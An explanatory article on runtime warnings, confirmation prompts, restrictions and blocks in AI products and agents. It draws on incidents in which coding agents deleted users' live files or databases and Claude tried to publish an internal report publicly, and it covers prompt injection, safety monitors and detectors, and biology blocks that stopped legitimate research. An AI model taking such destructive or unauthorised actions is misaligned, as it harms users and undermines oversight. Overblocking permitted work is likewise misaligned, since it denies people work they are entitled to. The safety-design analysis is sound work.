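# Runtime warnings, confirmation steps and restricted options in AI products

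## What warnings, confirmations and restrictions are

Runtime warnings, confirmation steps and restrictions are ways for an AI product to interrupt or limit its own use when harm is close. A chatbot may interrupt a conversation to warn of a danger it has detected. An agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running commands or sending messages, may stop and wait for a person's approval. Much of the vocabulary for these signals is older than AI products and comes from research on product labels, industrial alarms and web browser security.

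In September 2026 a developer lost 48,218 working files to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had asked the agent to copy some files, then repair and test the copies without touching the originals. Ten repair jobs went well, but the eleventh involved rebuilding the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's live files. While clearing out the copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only some 7,300 were meant to go. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the deletion took just over 100 seconds. The deletion also wiped the file copies and history in the developer's Git repository, which would normally have allowed a recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*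 covers another loss.

### Five ways to handle the deletion

Suppose the product could respond just before the agent ran the delete command. The weakest response is a static disclaimer, a message such as "AI can make mistakes" that is always shown, whatever the risk. The developer would have seen the same message during the ten harmless jobs and the eleventh. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* separates notices, which give people information for their own judgement, from warnings, which alert them to take immediate action against a hazard. A static disclaimer is a notice in this sense. It has no trigger (the rule or detector that decides when a signal appears), so it gives the developer no information about the specific command.

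A runtime warning appears during use when the system detects a specific risk. Here it might read "This command will also delete files outside the test copy." To produce it, the product needs a trigger that checks where each folder really leads. The warning does not stop the agent, so if the deletion continues while the message is on screen, the developer has less than two minutes to read it and step in.

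A confirmation step is a pause in which the system waits for a person to approve or refuse a proposed action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's "ask" rules bring up a prompt whenever the agent tries to use a given tool. The pause removes the time pressure, but the developer must then answer a question that may be poorly posed. A prompt that shows only a command to clear the test folder looks like routine tidying. If the ten earlier jobs had each ended with a similar prompt, the developer might also have had approval fatigue by the eleventh, which means approving requests without reading them after seeing many similar ones.

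A restriction removes or narrows options while a risk lasts and leaves some way to continue. The product might let the agent delete the 7,300 unwanted files but refuse to follow any pointer until the developer had dealt with the 614 folders. A sandbox is a standing restriction that confines a program to certain files or networks. The University of Vermont, in its guidance on Claude Code, notes that the operating system enforces the sandbox whatever a command does, and that users can widen its limits. A sandbox protects only what lies outside its boundary. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database because an over-broad sandbox had given it write access to the database during a development task.

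A block is a refusal that the user cannot override from the same screen. "Deny" rules in Claude Code work this way. One example from Anthropic leaves the agent's command line available but stops every call that matches `rm`, the Unix delete command. Deny rules apply even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. A developer who wrote such a rule could still remove it in the settings, but according to the University of Vermont, users cannot lift a deny rule that an organisation manages centrally.

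The developer in the September case had told the agent not to touch the originals, which was an instruction rather than a restriction or a block. Anthropic explains that the Claude Code program, not the model, enforces permission rules, so instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the program allows.

Confirmation steps and limits on what an agent can access are now common. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval at runtime, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write rules for the agent's behaviour. Some of those rules are plain-language instructions that the model has to interpret, so fewer than 14 systems let users write rules that strictly block an action.

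Friction is a broader term for any deliberate delay or extra step that makes an action harder to take without thought. *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* (La Rosa and Beretta, 2025) describes it as intentional design constraints that slow or challenge an interaction so that people deliberate. A confirmation step is friction, and so is a delete button that stays grey for five seconds. Friction can be used even when no risk has been detected. For example, one technique La Rosa and Beretta list makes people wait before they see an AI system's answer. They also caution that too much friction causes frustration and even habituation, the decline in a person's response to a signal that is repeated without consequence.

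### Passive and interruptive signals

Cranor places security messages on a scale from passive ones, which may only change an icon's colour, to active ones, which the user must respond to before continuing the task. In the deletion case, a passive signal could be one line about linked folders in the agent's scrolling log, while an interruptive signal would halt the agent. The difference grows when nobody is watching, because a developer at lunch misses both signals, but the agent will still be halted when the developer comes back.

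In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong compared interruptive and passive warnings in web browsers. They invited sixty people to what looked like a study of online shopping and sent them fake Amazon and eBay emails with links to imitation login pages. Among those who saw an interruptive warning, 79% heeded it. Ten people got a passive warning, a small box with no choices or recommendation, and nine of them still entered their details, as did nine of the ten who got no warning.

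Interrupting users did not always stop them, however. All twenty Firefox users obeyed the browser's interruptive warning, but nine of the nineteen who saw the one in Internet Explorer entered their details anyway. The groups were small and based on the browser people already used, so differences between the users could explain some of the gap. But Egelman and colleagues found no difference between the groups in reported internet use, and many of the Internet Explorer users mistook the warning for a milder one they had seen before.

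### End users and professional operators

An end user meets a warning in the middle of another task, usually with no training for it, whereas a professional operator supervises a system as a job and knows its alarms in advance. Power plant operators, for example, train for each alarm so that they can respond without looking up the procedure (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002, *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*). Such training matters most when the response has to be immediate or complex, because a short message cannot hold all the instructions.

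A signal to an operator can therefore be a code or a tone, while a signal to an end user has to include an explanation. Chatbot users and most drivers are end users, and a clinician reading alerts in a hospital system is closer to an operator. Someone running a coding agent falls between the two, with technical skill but typically no training in how to respond to the agent's alarms. A developer who can read a delete command may not see at a glance what it will delete.

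### The chain from signal to action

The psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, to explain why warnings work or fail. In this model, a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver, who processes it in stages. Mayhorn and Wogalter, in *Preface to the Special Issue*, list these stages as attention (first switching to the warning, then staying on it), comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and behaviour. A person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, judge it worth acting on, and then act, and processing can stop at any stage. The person's characteristics and other things in the surroundings affect every stage.

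The developer may never notice the runtime warning about files outside the test copy because it scrolls past among hundreds of lines of output. Egelman and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a passive browser warning. It took up to five seconds to appear, and six of the ten participants missed it at least once because they were already typing and their keystrokes dismissed it.

Comprehension fails if the message reads "614 reparse points detected" and the developer does not know that "reparse point" is the Windows term for such pointers. Cranor points out that people may also understand that they are in danger but not know what to do, which is why a good warning includes specific instructions. In the browser experiment, 27 of the 47 people who noticed a warning understood that it concerned fraudulent websites. One of the others thought it meant "someone got my password".

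The developer may also not believe the warning. They have told the agent to leave the originals alone and have watched ten jobs go well, so a message about live files looks like a mistake by the detector. Distrust was the main reason people gave for ignoring warnings in the browser study, cited by all but three of those who ignored one.

Even a developer who believes the warning may not think it worth stopping for, because this is the last of eleven jobs and they assume Git can restore anything that goes missing. In the real case, the deletion also removed Git's stored copies, so a warning that mentioned them might have changed the decision. One of the browser users said that because the warning page offered a way to continue, "I figured it couldn't be that bad".

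The last link is behaviour, which fails when the developer decides to stop the agent but cannot find the control, presses the wrong key or is too slow. Cranor extended C-HIP for computer security by adding two components: capabilities, because systems sometimes require people to do things they cannot do, and interference, which covers attackers who tamper with the message. For agents, the obvious source of interference is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads to redirect what it does. A hidden instruction might lead the agent to describe a destructive command as a cleanup in the text it shows for approval.

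The chain is more useful as a checklist for finding faults than as an account of how people think, because people skip or repeat steps. Cranor offers the extended version as a checklist for the same reason. Two participants in the browser study closed the warning page without reading it and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times before concluding that the website was broken, so they stayed safe without understanding the warning.

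### False alarms, misses and two kinds of trust

How much people believe a warning depends partly on how often earlier warnings were right. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for scoring detectors, sorts every case by whether there was a danger and whether a warning appeared.

| | The deletion would reach live files | The deletion would stay in the test copy |
|---|---|---|
| A signal appears | Hit | False alarm |
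| No signal appears | Miss | Correct rejection |

A false alarm is a signal that appears when there is no real danger, and a miss is a real danger for which no signal appears. Precision is the share of signals that point to a real danger. It depends on both how common the danger is and how good the detector is. Product teams often look instead at the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismiss in order to continue. This rate is hard to interpret without the precision, because users are right to dismiss false alarms.

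In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is following a warning when it appears, for example by halting the agent at the prompt. Reliance on silence, which Meyer calls simply "reliance", is taking no precautions because no warning has appeared, as when a developer makes no backup because no prompt has come up. Both differ from overreliance, which is accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong. A developer overrelies, for example, by approving the fatal cleanup because the agent's description of it sounds competent.

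False alarms can make people rely less on silence, although in theory they should affect only compliance. Compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on the share of silent moments that are safe, which only misses can lower. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. For one group, a spoken alert announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, a precision of 56%. Silence always meant there was no failure, and the experimenters had told these students which kind of error to expect. Yet even in trials with no alert and no failure, they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge.

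Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found the same lopsided pattern in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). Sixty students searched blurred images for a target digit after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". The accuracy of the green cues did not affect how far people followed the red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were right, people gave no weight to the green cues either, although 90% of those were correct. A green cue is an explicit all-clear, so this experiment bears on silence less directly than the joystick study does. Both studies suggest that needless deletion prompts from a coding agent make the developer take the next prompt less seriously and also stop trusting the agent when no prompt appears.

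## Choosing whether to warn, ask, restrict or block

Standard practice among safety engineers is to remove a hazard if they can, guard against it if they cannot, and warn people only about the danger that is left. In the September deletion, a test copy made of real duplicates, with no folders pointing to live files, would have removed the hazard. A sandbox around the test copy would have been a guard, and a message about files outside it would have been a warning.

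Warnings come last because they work only if a person notices, understands and believes them and then acts in time, while a guard works even when nobody is paying attention. Cranor likewise advised designers of computer security systems to keep people out of the loop wherever possible.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which automated blocking stopped far more dangerous commands than asking users did. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky commands, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than developers whose live files were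 at risk. The gap was smaller in real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Better training can reduce the hazard at its source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which models worked in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. OpenAI counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a bad outcome 18.8% of the time, which fell to 8.0% when OpenAI gave it a policy on when to stop and ask the user. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. OpenAI designed the tests to be hard, so these rates don't represent everyday use, but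 the better-trained model had fewer bad outcomes without the policy than the older one had with it. The policy still helped with purchases and payments, cutting Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%.

Removing a hazard often removes something useful too. Blocking an assistant from sending email prevents it from leaking secrets that way, but also prevents it from emailing customers. Most products therefore combine warnings, confirmation steps and restricted options. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI launched the agent with its memory switched off so that a prompt injection could not extract anything from it. OpenAI also limited the agent's terminal to a narrow set of downloads. It relied on confirmation steps for purchases and emails, where only the user could tell whether the action was right.

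### Four questions about the remaining risk

After a team has removed and guarded against the risks it can, it has to choose how to respond to the rest. The choice depends on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, who bears it, and whether the user has information the system lacks.

Severity should be rated by the worst plausible result, because a delete command is usually harmless. A team could borrow reference points from the 0-to-10 scale Anthropic used to grade harm in Claude Code sessions. On that scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

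That scale combines severity with reversibility, but it helps to judge them separately. If the user can easily undo an action, the product can let it run and show what happened, which takes less of the user's attention than asking beforehand. This only works if the means of undoing the action survives it, and in the September case the Git history did not survive.

Who bears the harm matters because users can accept risks only on their own behalf. A developer may take risks with a hobby project but cannot consent for the customers whose records are in a company database.

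The main reason to ask rather than block is that the user may know something the system doesn't. A command that wipes a database might be a disaster or a routine reset of test data, and the developer usually knows which. But asking helps only if the system has reason to trust the answer. A virologist and a would-be attacker can type the same sentence, so a confirmation step would not distinguish them, and any check on who they are has to happen outside the conversation.

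The table works six actions through the questions.

| Action | How severe? | Can it be undone? | Who bears the harm? | What might the user know? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent overwrites its own scratch file | Trivial | Yes | The user | Little that matters | Let it run and keep a log |
| A coding agent clears a test folder that links to live files | Serious | Only from a separate backup | The user, perhaps an employer | Whether the linked files matter | Restriction: delete the ordinary files but leave the links until the user has dealt with them |
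| An agent emails a price quote to a customer | Moderate | No | The user and the customer | Whether the price and recipient are right | Confirmation step that shows both |
| An agent publishes an internal report on a public site | Serious | No, once someone has copied it | The employer and anyone named in the report | Whether the report is already public | Block, with private sharing still available |
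| A chatbot gives an adult a plan for a five-day fast | Possibly serious | Usually, if the person stops in time | The user | Their health, and whether a doctor is supervising | Runtime warning that lists the signs to stop |
| A chatbot explains how to make a virus spread more easily | Catastrophic | No | The public | Whether they do legitimate research, which a chat cannot verify | Block, with a separate route for vetted researchers |

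A confirmation step could also have been used for the folder of links, but a restriction does not depend on the developer reading an eleventh prompt closely. The public report is a real case from inside Anthropic. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

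The fasting plan is the least settled of the six. A warning lets an adult who has thought about the risk make their own choice, but it is a poor response to someone with an eating disorder, because the illness affects their judgement about food. OpenAI sets stricter limits on such topics for users it believes are under 18.

### Restriction patterns in use

OpenAI's watch mode lets an agent work only while its user is present. It switches on when ChatGPT agent uses its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stays on for the rest of the task. The agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation, which guards against harm that happens while nobody is there to stop it. But activity is only a rough sign of attention, because a person can keep the conversation open while thinking about something else. Watch mode also suits short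 tasks better than jobs that run for hours, because the point of giving an agent a long job is to be able to walk away.

Users or administrators turn on Lockdown Mode in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents it as a defence against prompt injections that try to send private data to an attacker. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also limits or turns off images in responses, Deep Research (which compiles reports from many sources), Agent Mode, network access from the Canvas editor, live connections to other services, and file downloads. OpenAI offered the mode to organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June.

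Lockdown Mode can stop an attack without detecting it, so disguising malicious instructions does not help an attacker. However, it also disables the same features when there is no attack. OpenAI therefore describes it as unnecessary for most users and aims it at people such as executives and security teams. Administrators can still choose which connected apps, and which actions within them, remain available.

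Some restrictions depend on the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more conservatively when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from these users, and that the company uses more context when monitoring them. The model may therefore answer a question from one account and refuse the same question from another. This spares most people the stricter rules, but someone OpenAI has flagged by mistake will face them repeatedly, and rewording a single request will not fix the problem.

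OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for steps that the user has not authorised. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue. When other software calls the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), there may be no person to ask, and the task stops.

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check is designed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies". The main example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode, which brings back confirmation steps, or run the command by hand. Leaving auto mode takes one key combination in the terminal, so the barrier is lower than the name suggests. Administrators can add their own hard denies.

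When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. This lets users continue when the check keeps blocking legitimate work. But it also gives the decision back to a person just when the agent has repeatedly tried actions that the check flagged as dangerous, and the experiment with paid testers suggests that many people would approve them. The approval prompt should therefore show what the check has blocked and why.

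### What users see after a biology or cybersecurity block

Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and it has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A user who triggers one usually still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the app shows a notice about the switch and labels the response with the name of the model that wrote it. Biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The conversation stays on that Opus model until the user switches back.

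Users can turn this switching off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message and retry, or send it to a weaker model themselves. The safeguards also check web pages, files and other material that Claude reads, so they may block a request even when the user typed nothing risky. A notice that mentions only "your message" would mislead that user about the cause.

GPT-6.2 users get a plainer refusal. OpenAI advises people who think a safety check is mistaken to click the thumbs-down button where there is one. If a harmless or authorised request is blocked repeatedly, they can write to support with the exact safety message, model, time, request ID and a short description of the task. OpenAI warned in June 2026 that feedback does not immediately lift checks on an account. Anthropic likewise uses complaints about mistaken blocks to narrow its safeguards. Neither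 process offers much help to someone who needs a block lifted the same day.

Applying for access is a slower but more useful route:

- **Cybersecurity:** Individuals, companies and governments can apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme through its OpenAI help page. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program, which it has expanded to cover newer models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 itself is open only to vetted organisations.
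- **Biology:** OpenAI's Trusted Access is for eligible researchers at approved organisations. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for organisations that do legitimate research, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains.

An independent security researcher can therefore apply to OpenAI alone, while an independent biologist has no comparable route through these programmes.

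Outside testing indicates that the biology blocks stop dangerous requests. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio asked the model to help evade the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. Every version with the full production safeguards refused every request. An early version refused only 2.1% without the separate biology classifiers, so nearly all of its refusals under the full safeguards came from the classifiers. OpenAI then supplied an update that refused every request even without them. The test did not measure how often the model or its safeguards mistakenly refuse harmless requests.

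### What restrictions cost

The most direct drawback of blocking is that it prevents legitimate use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Anthropic argued in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that this was worthwhile because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it revised the safeguards and cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. That figure measures the drop in interruptions, but not whether more dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic still advises professional biologists against using Fable models for research.

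Anthropic charges for biology requests that its safeguards stop before Claude has written anything, so users can end up paying for requests that were blocked by mistake. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. OpenAI has warned that its checks on Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that does not appear to involve cybersecurity.

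Restrictions can also drive people to modes with no protection. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that permission fatigue had been pushing its engineers toward that mode before the company adopted auto mode.

The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* that OpenAI's model deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when they ran it in Full Access Mode without a sandbox. The model tried to change `$HOME`, the setting that tells programs where a user's personal folder is, to point to a temporary directory, but mistakenly wiped the personal folder instead. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake" that should not happen even in an unprotected mode, and said it was adding safeguards and changing its documentation to steer developers towards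 safer modes. The Decoder does not explain why these users had chosen full access, so the deletions are evidence that unprotected modes are dangerous, but they do not prove that prompts drove people to use them.

An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives a rough measure of how much protection users lose with full access. The testers hid malicious instructions in content that coding agents would read. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer on. For Anthropic's newest models, the average rate was 0.09% without protection, and no attacks succeeded in auto mode. The danger of an unprotected mode therefore depends heavily on the model. A middle setting, such as free use of one folder with no network access, gives impatient users an alternative to full access.

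A third drawback is that warnings and confirmation steps shift responsibility to the user. Anthropic acknowledges that developers who work with permission prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. If a command causes a disaster, the log will show that the developer approved it, but it is fair to hold the developer responsible only if the prompt made the consequences clear and the developer had a realistic chance to read it. Auto mode makes many of these decisions for the developer, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

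### The argument for letting users decide

OpenAI keeps features that connect ChatGPT and Codex to the web but labels them "Elevated Risk". Some of the risks have no complete technical fix yet, but some users may be comfortable with them, and OpenAI believes those users should be able to decide for themselves. In Codex, for example, the label appears on the screen where a developer turns on internet access, with an explanation of what will change and when access is appropriate.

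Besides convenience, one reason to warn users rather than block them is that adults generally know their own aims and circumstances better than a software company does. A block restricts every user as if they were the most reckless or malicious one. People also learn about the risk from a warning, while a block may teach them only to rephrase the request or use another product.

The argument fails when someone else bears the harm. A lawyer who connects an inbox to an agent may accept the risk of a prompt injection, but the clients whose letters are in that inbox have not agreed to it. A user who asks for help making a virus more contagious may be the source of the danger, and a warning would at most confirm to an attacker that they were on the right track. John Stuart Mill drew a similar line in *On Liberty* (1859), where he allowed society to coerce people to prevent harm to others but not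 for their own good.

Almost any action could affect someone else, though, so the risk to others should have to reach some threshold before it justifies a block. If a remote chance of harm were enough, users would have little left to decide. Blocks can also hurt third parties. A hospital is less safe if its security team cannot get help finding a flaw that attackers may already know about. This is the best reason for vetted access, which lets a company withhold a dangerous capability from the public but still provide it to defenders.

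The argument also depends on the user understanding the choice. Someone who turns on internet access because a setup guide told them to has not really accepted the risk of prompt injection, even if the label states it. When the harm would be severe and most users cannot judge it, a safer default that they can deliberately override is a better way to respect their choice than a warning they do not understand.

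### Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law will limit these choices for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk category covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A coding agent or chatbot does not fall under Article 14 merely because it could cause damage.

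The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, a tendency towards overreliance
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely with a stop button or similar control.

These measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

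Article 14 does not require a confirmation step before every action. A team could meet much of it with clear displays, a reliable stop control and trained staff. An approval screen that people click through by habit would be hard to call effective oversight, even though it formally allows them to refuse. Article 9, on risk management, follows the safety engineers' order of preference. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and to give users information and, where appropriate, training.

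As of December 2026, the requirements in Article 14 do not yet apply. The European Commission had expected the high-risk rules to start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments now in force, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for Annex I products.

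## Deciding when the signal should appear

After choosing a response, a team needs a trigger to produce it at the right moments. A trigger can use fixed rules, a classifier, a probe on the model's internal activity, a model-generated request for user input, or evidence that builds up over a session. Products often combine several triggers because each misses dangers that another might catch.

### Sources of a trigger

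A fixed rule matches a pattern, such as any command that begins with `rm`. Rules are fast and predictable and take little compute, but they match the wording of a command rather than its effect. A rule against `rm` stops the deletion of a scratch file but doesn't catch a script that empties a whole folder. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue agents, included a fixed-pattern guard that caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. Users' own rules can also be too loose. Anthropic found in June 2026 that nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules allowing shell commands without a prompt, and that most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run.

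A classifier, often a language model, assesses whether a conversation or proposed action is dangerous. It can distinguish a real deletion from the same command quoted in a note, but it misses dangers that depend on information it does not have. A classifier given only the September delete command could not have detected that some of the folders pointed to live files. Whether an action is permitted is also separate from whether its content is harmful. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a content-safety guardrail allowed 72 of 80 forbidden actions.

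A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model has already computed these numbers, a probe needs little extra computation to score every word fragment, and it can flag harm halfway through an answer. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on their company's own model. They compared it with a language model that read the text, and calibrated both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and the language model caught 72.7%.

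Earlier probes were less accurate than language-model classifiers, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that they performed poorly on long inputs when trained on short ones. Google got the best accuracy for the cost by pairing probes with a prompted classifier. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting the model usually lacks. It can detect only what those internals represent, so it would probably miss an honest mistake such as the September deletion.

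The model itself can also stop and ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, such as a missing fact or a conflict between two records, that made it wrong to go ahead with one of them. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but refused or asked in only 59.1% of those they should not have. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when the task was only to write a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the evidence in a tool's output.

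Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, found that GPT-6 Astra asked one in 23.0% of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Across all models, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated.

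Telling a model to ask more or fewer clarifying questions tends to replace one kind of error with another. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a set of ambiguous data-science tasks, a permissive policy led agents to ask about tasks that were already clear. Under a conservative policy, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about only 5% of the tasks that left out how to measure success. Agents that go ahead may also fail to mention the danger afterwards. In one set of tasks in *SEAM* (2026), computer-use agents confirmed something harmful in 18% to 94% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. In more than four-fifths of those runs, they never named the risk.

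Some dangers become visible only over many steps. An agent that searches for a login token once may be doing an ordinary repair, but repeated searches through many files suggest that it is looking for access nobody gave it. Waiting for more evidence delays the alarm, though. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested monitors that followed maths solutions step by step and raised an alarm once the signs of an error had built up. The more complex monitors caught more errors than the simple ones, but much later. This kind of trigger would have been little use in the September deletion, which happened too quickly and followed jobs that had gone well.

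*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) recommends three layers, none sufficient alone. Developers train the model to hesitate, the program around it makes it easy for the model to ask questions, and the operating system blocks destructive commands or requires confirmation when the first two layers fail.

### Base rates and precision

When danger is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 actions, it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, is 90 ÷ (90 + 999), or about 8%.

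The general formula is:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of actions that are dangerous), r is the share of dangerous actions the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Per 100,000 actions | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught | 90 | 90 |
| Dangers missed | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 999 | About 100 |
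| Precision | About 8% | About 47% |

Catching all 100 dangers at the 1% false-alarm rate would raise precision to only about 9%, so a team that wants people to believe its warnings gains much more by reducing false alarms.

Published tests often contain far more attacks than a product would meet, which makes a detector's alerts look more reliable than they would be in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One of the paper's own detectors ranked a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were attacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be right, and if 0.1% were attacked, only 0.4% would be.

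Precision also depends on what the harmless work looks like. At the 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% with ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% with harmless sessions that resembled attacks. New tools can also make the same threshold produce more false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names to imitate a product full of unfamiliar tools, the false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%.

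*StepShield* reports a precision of about 60% for a language model that caught 95.4% of rogue cases with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, on a test set where 8.1% of cases were rogue. If only 1 in 1,000 cases were rogue, the same detector's precision would be below 2%.

False alarms also add up when a product checks several rules at once. If 23 rules each had a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors were independent, about 21% of harmless actions would set off at least one rule. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) measured this effect with classifiers that compared each tool call with 23 rules. When each rule was written as one sentence, the eight leading models had false-alarm rates of 1.2% to 2.7% per rule but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions.

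When Beno added examples of what each rule did and did not cover, one model went from interrupting 30.6% of harmless actions to 4.8%, and from catching 89.3% of hazards to 98.2%. Beno's company makes the product that uses these rules, and the test actions were synthetic. But the same model improved on scenarios written later, where its needless interruptions fell from 25.0% to 6.7%.

### Setting the threshold

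Most detectors produce a score, and the team decides how high the score must be before a signal appears. A warning or confirmation step pays when:

p × h × L > c

In this formula, p is the chance that the action is dangerous, h is the chance that the user heeds the warning, L is the loss if the danger goes ahead, and c is the cost of interrupting. The left side is the average loss that the warning prevents. Dividing both sides by h × L gives the threshold:

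p > c ÷ (h × L)

Let c be $0.50, about half a minute of a developer's time at $60 an hour, and let L be $5,000. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, h was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A prompt is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.06% at h = 17%, or 0.2% at h = 5%. If the user could undo the damage for $50, the chance of danger would have to be nearly 6% even at h = 17%.

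A team can estimate p, the probability that an action is dangerous, by checking what fraction of past actions with similar detector scores turned out to be dangerous. The score itself is usually not a true probability, so a score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean a 50% chance of danger.

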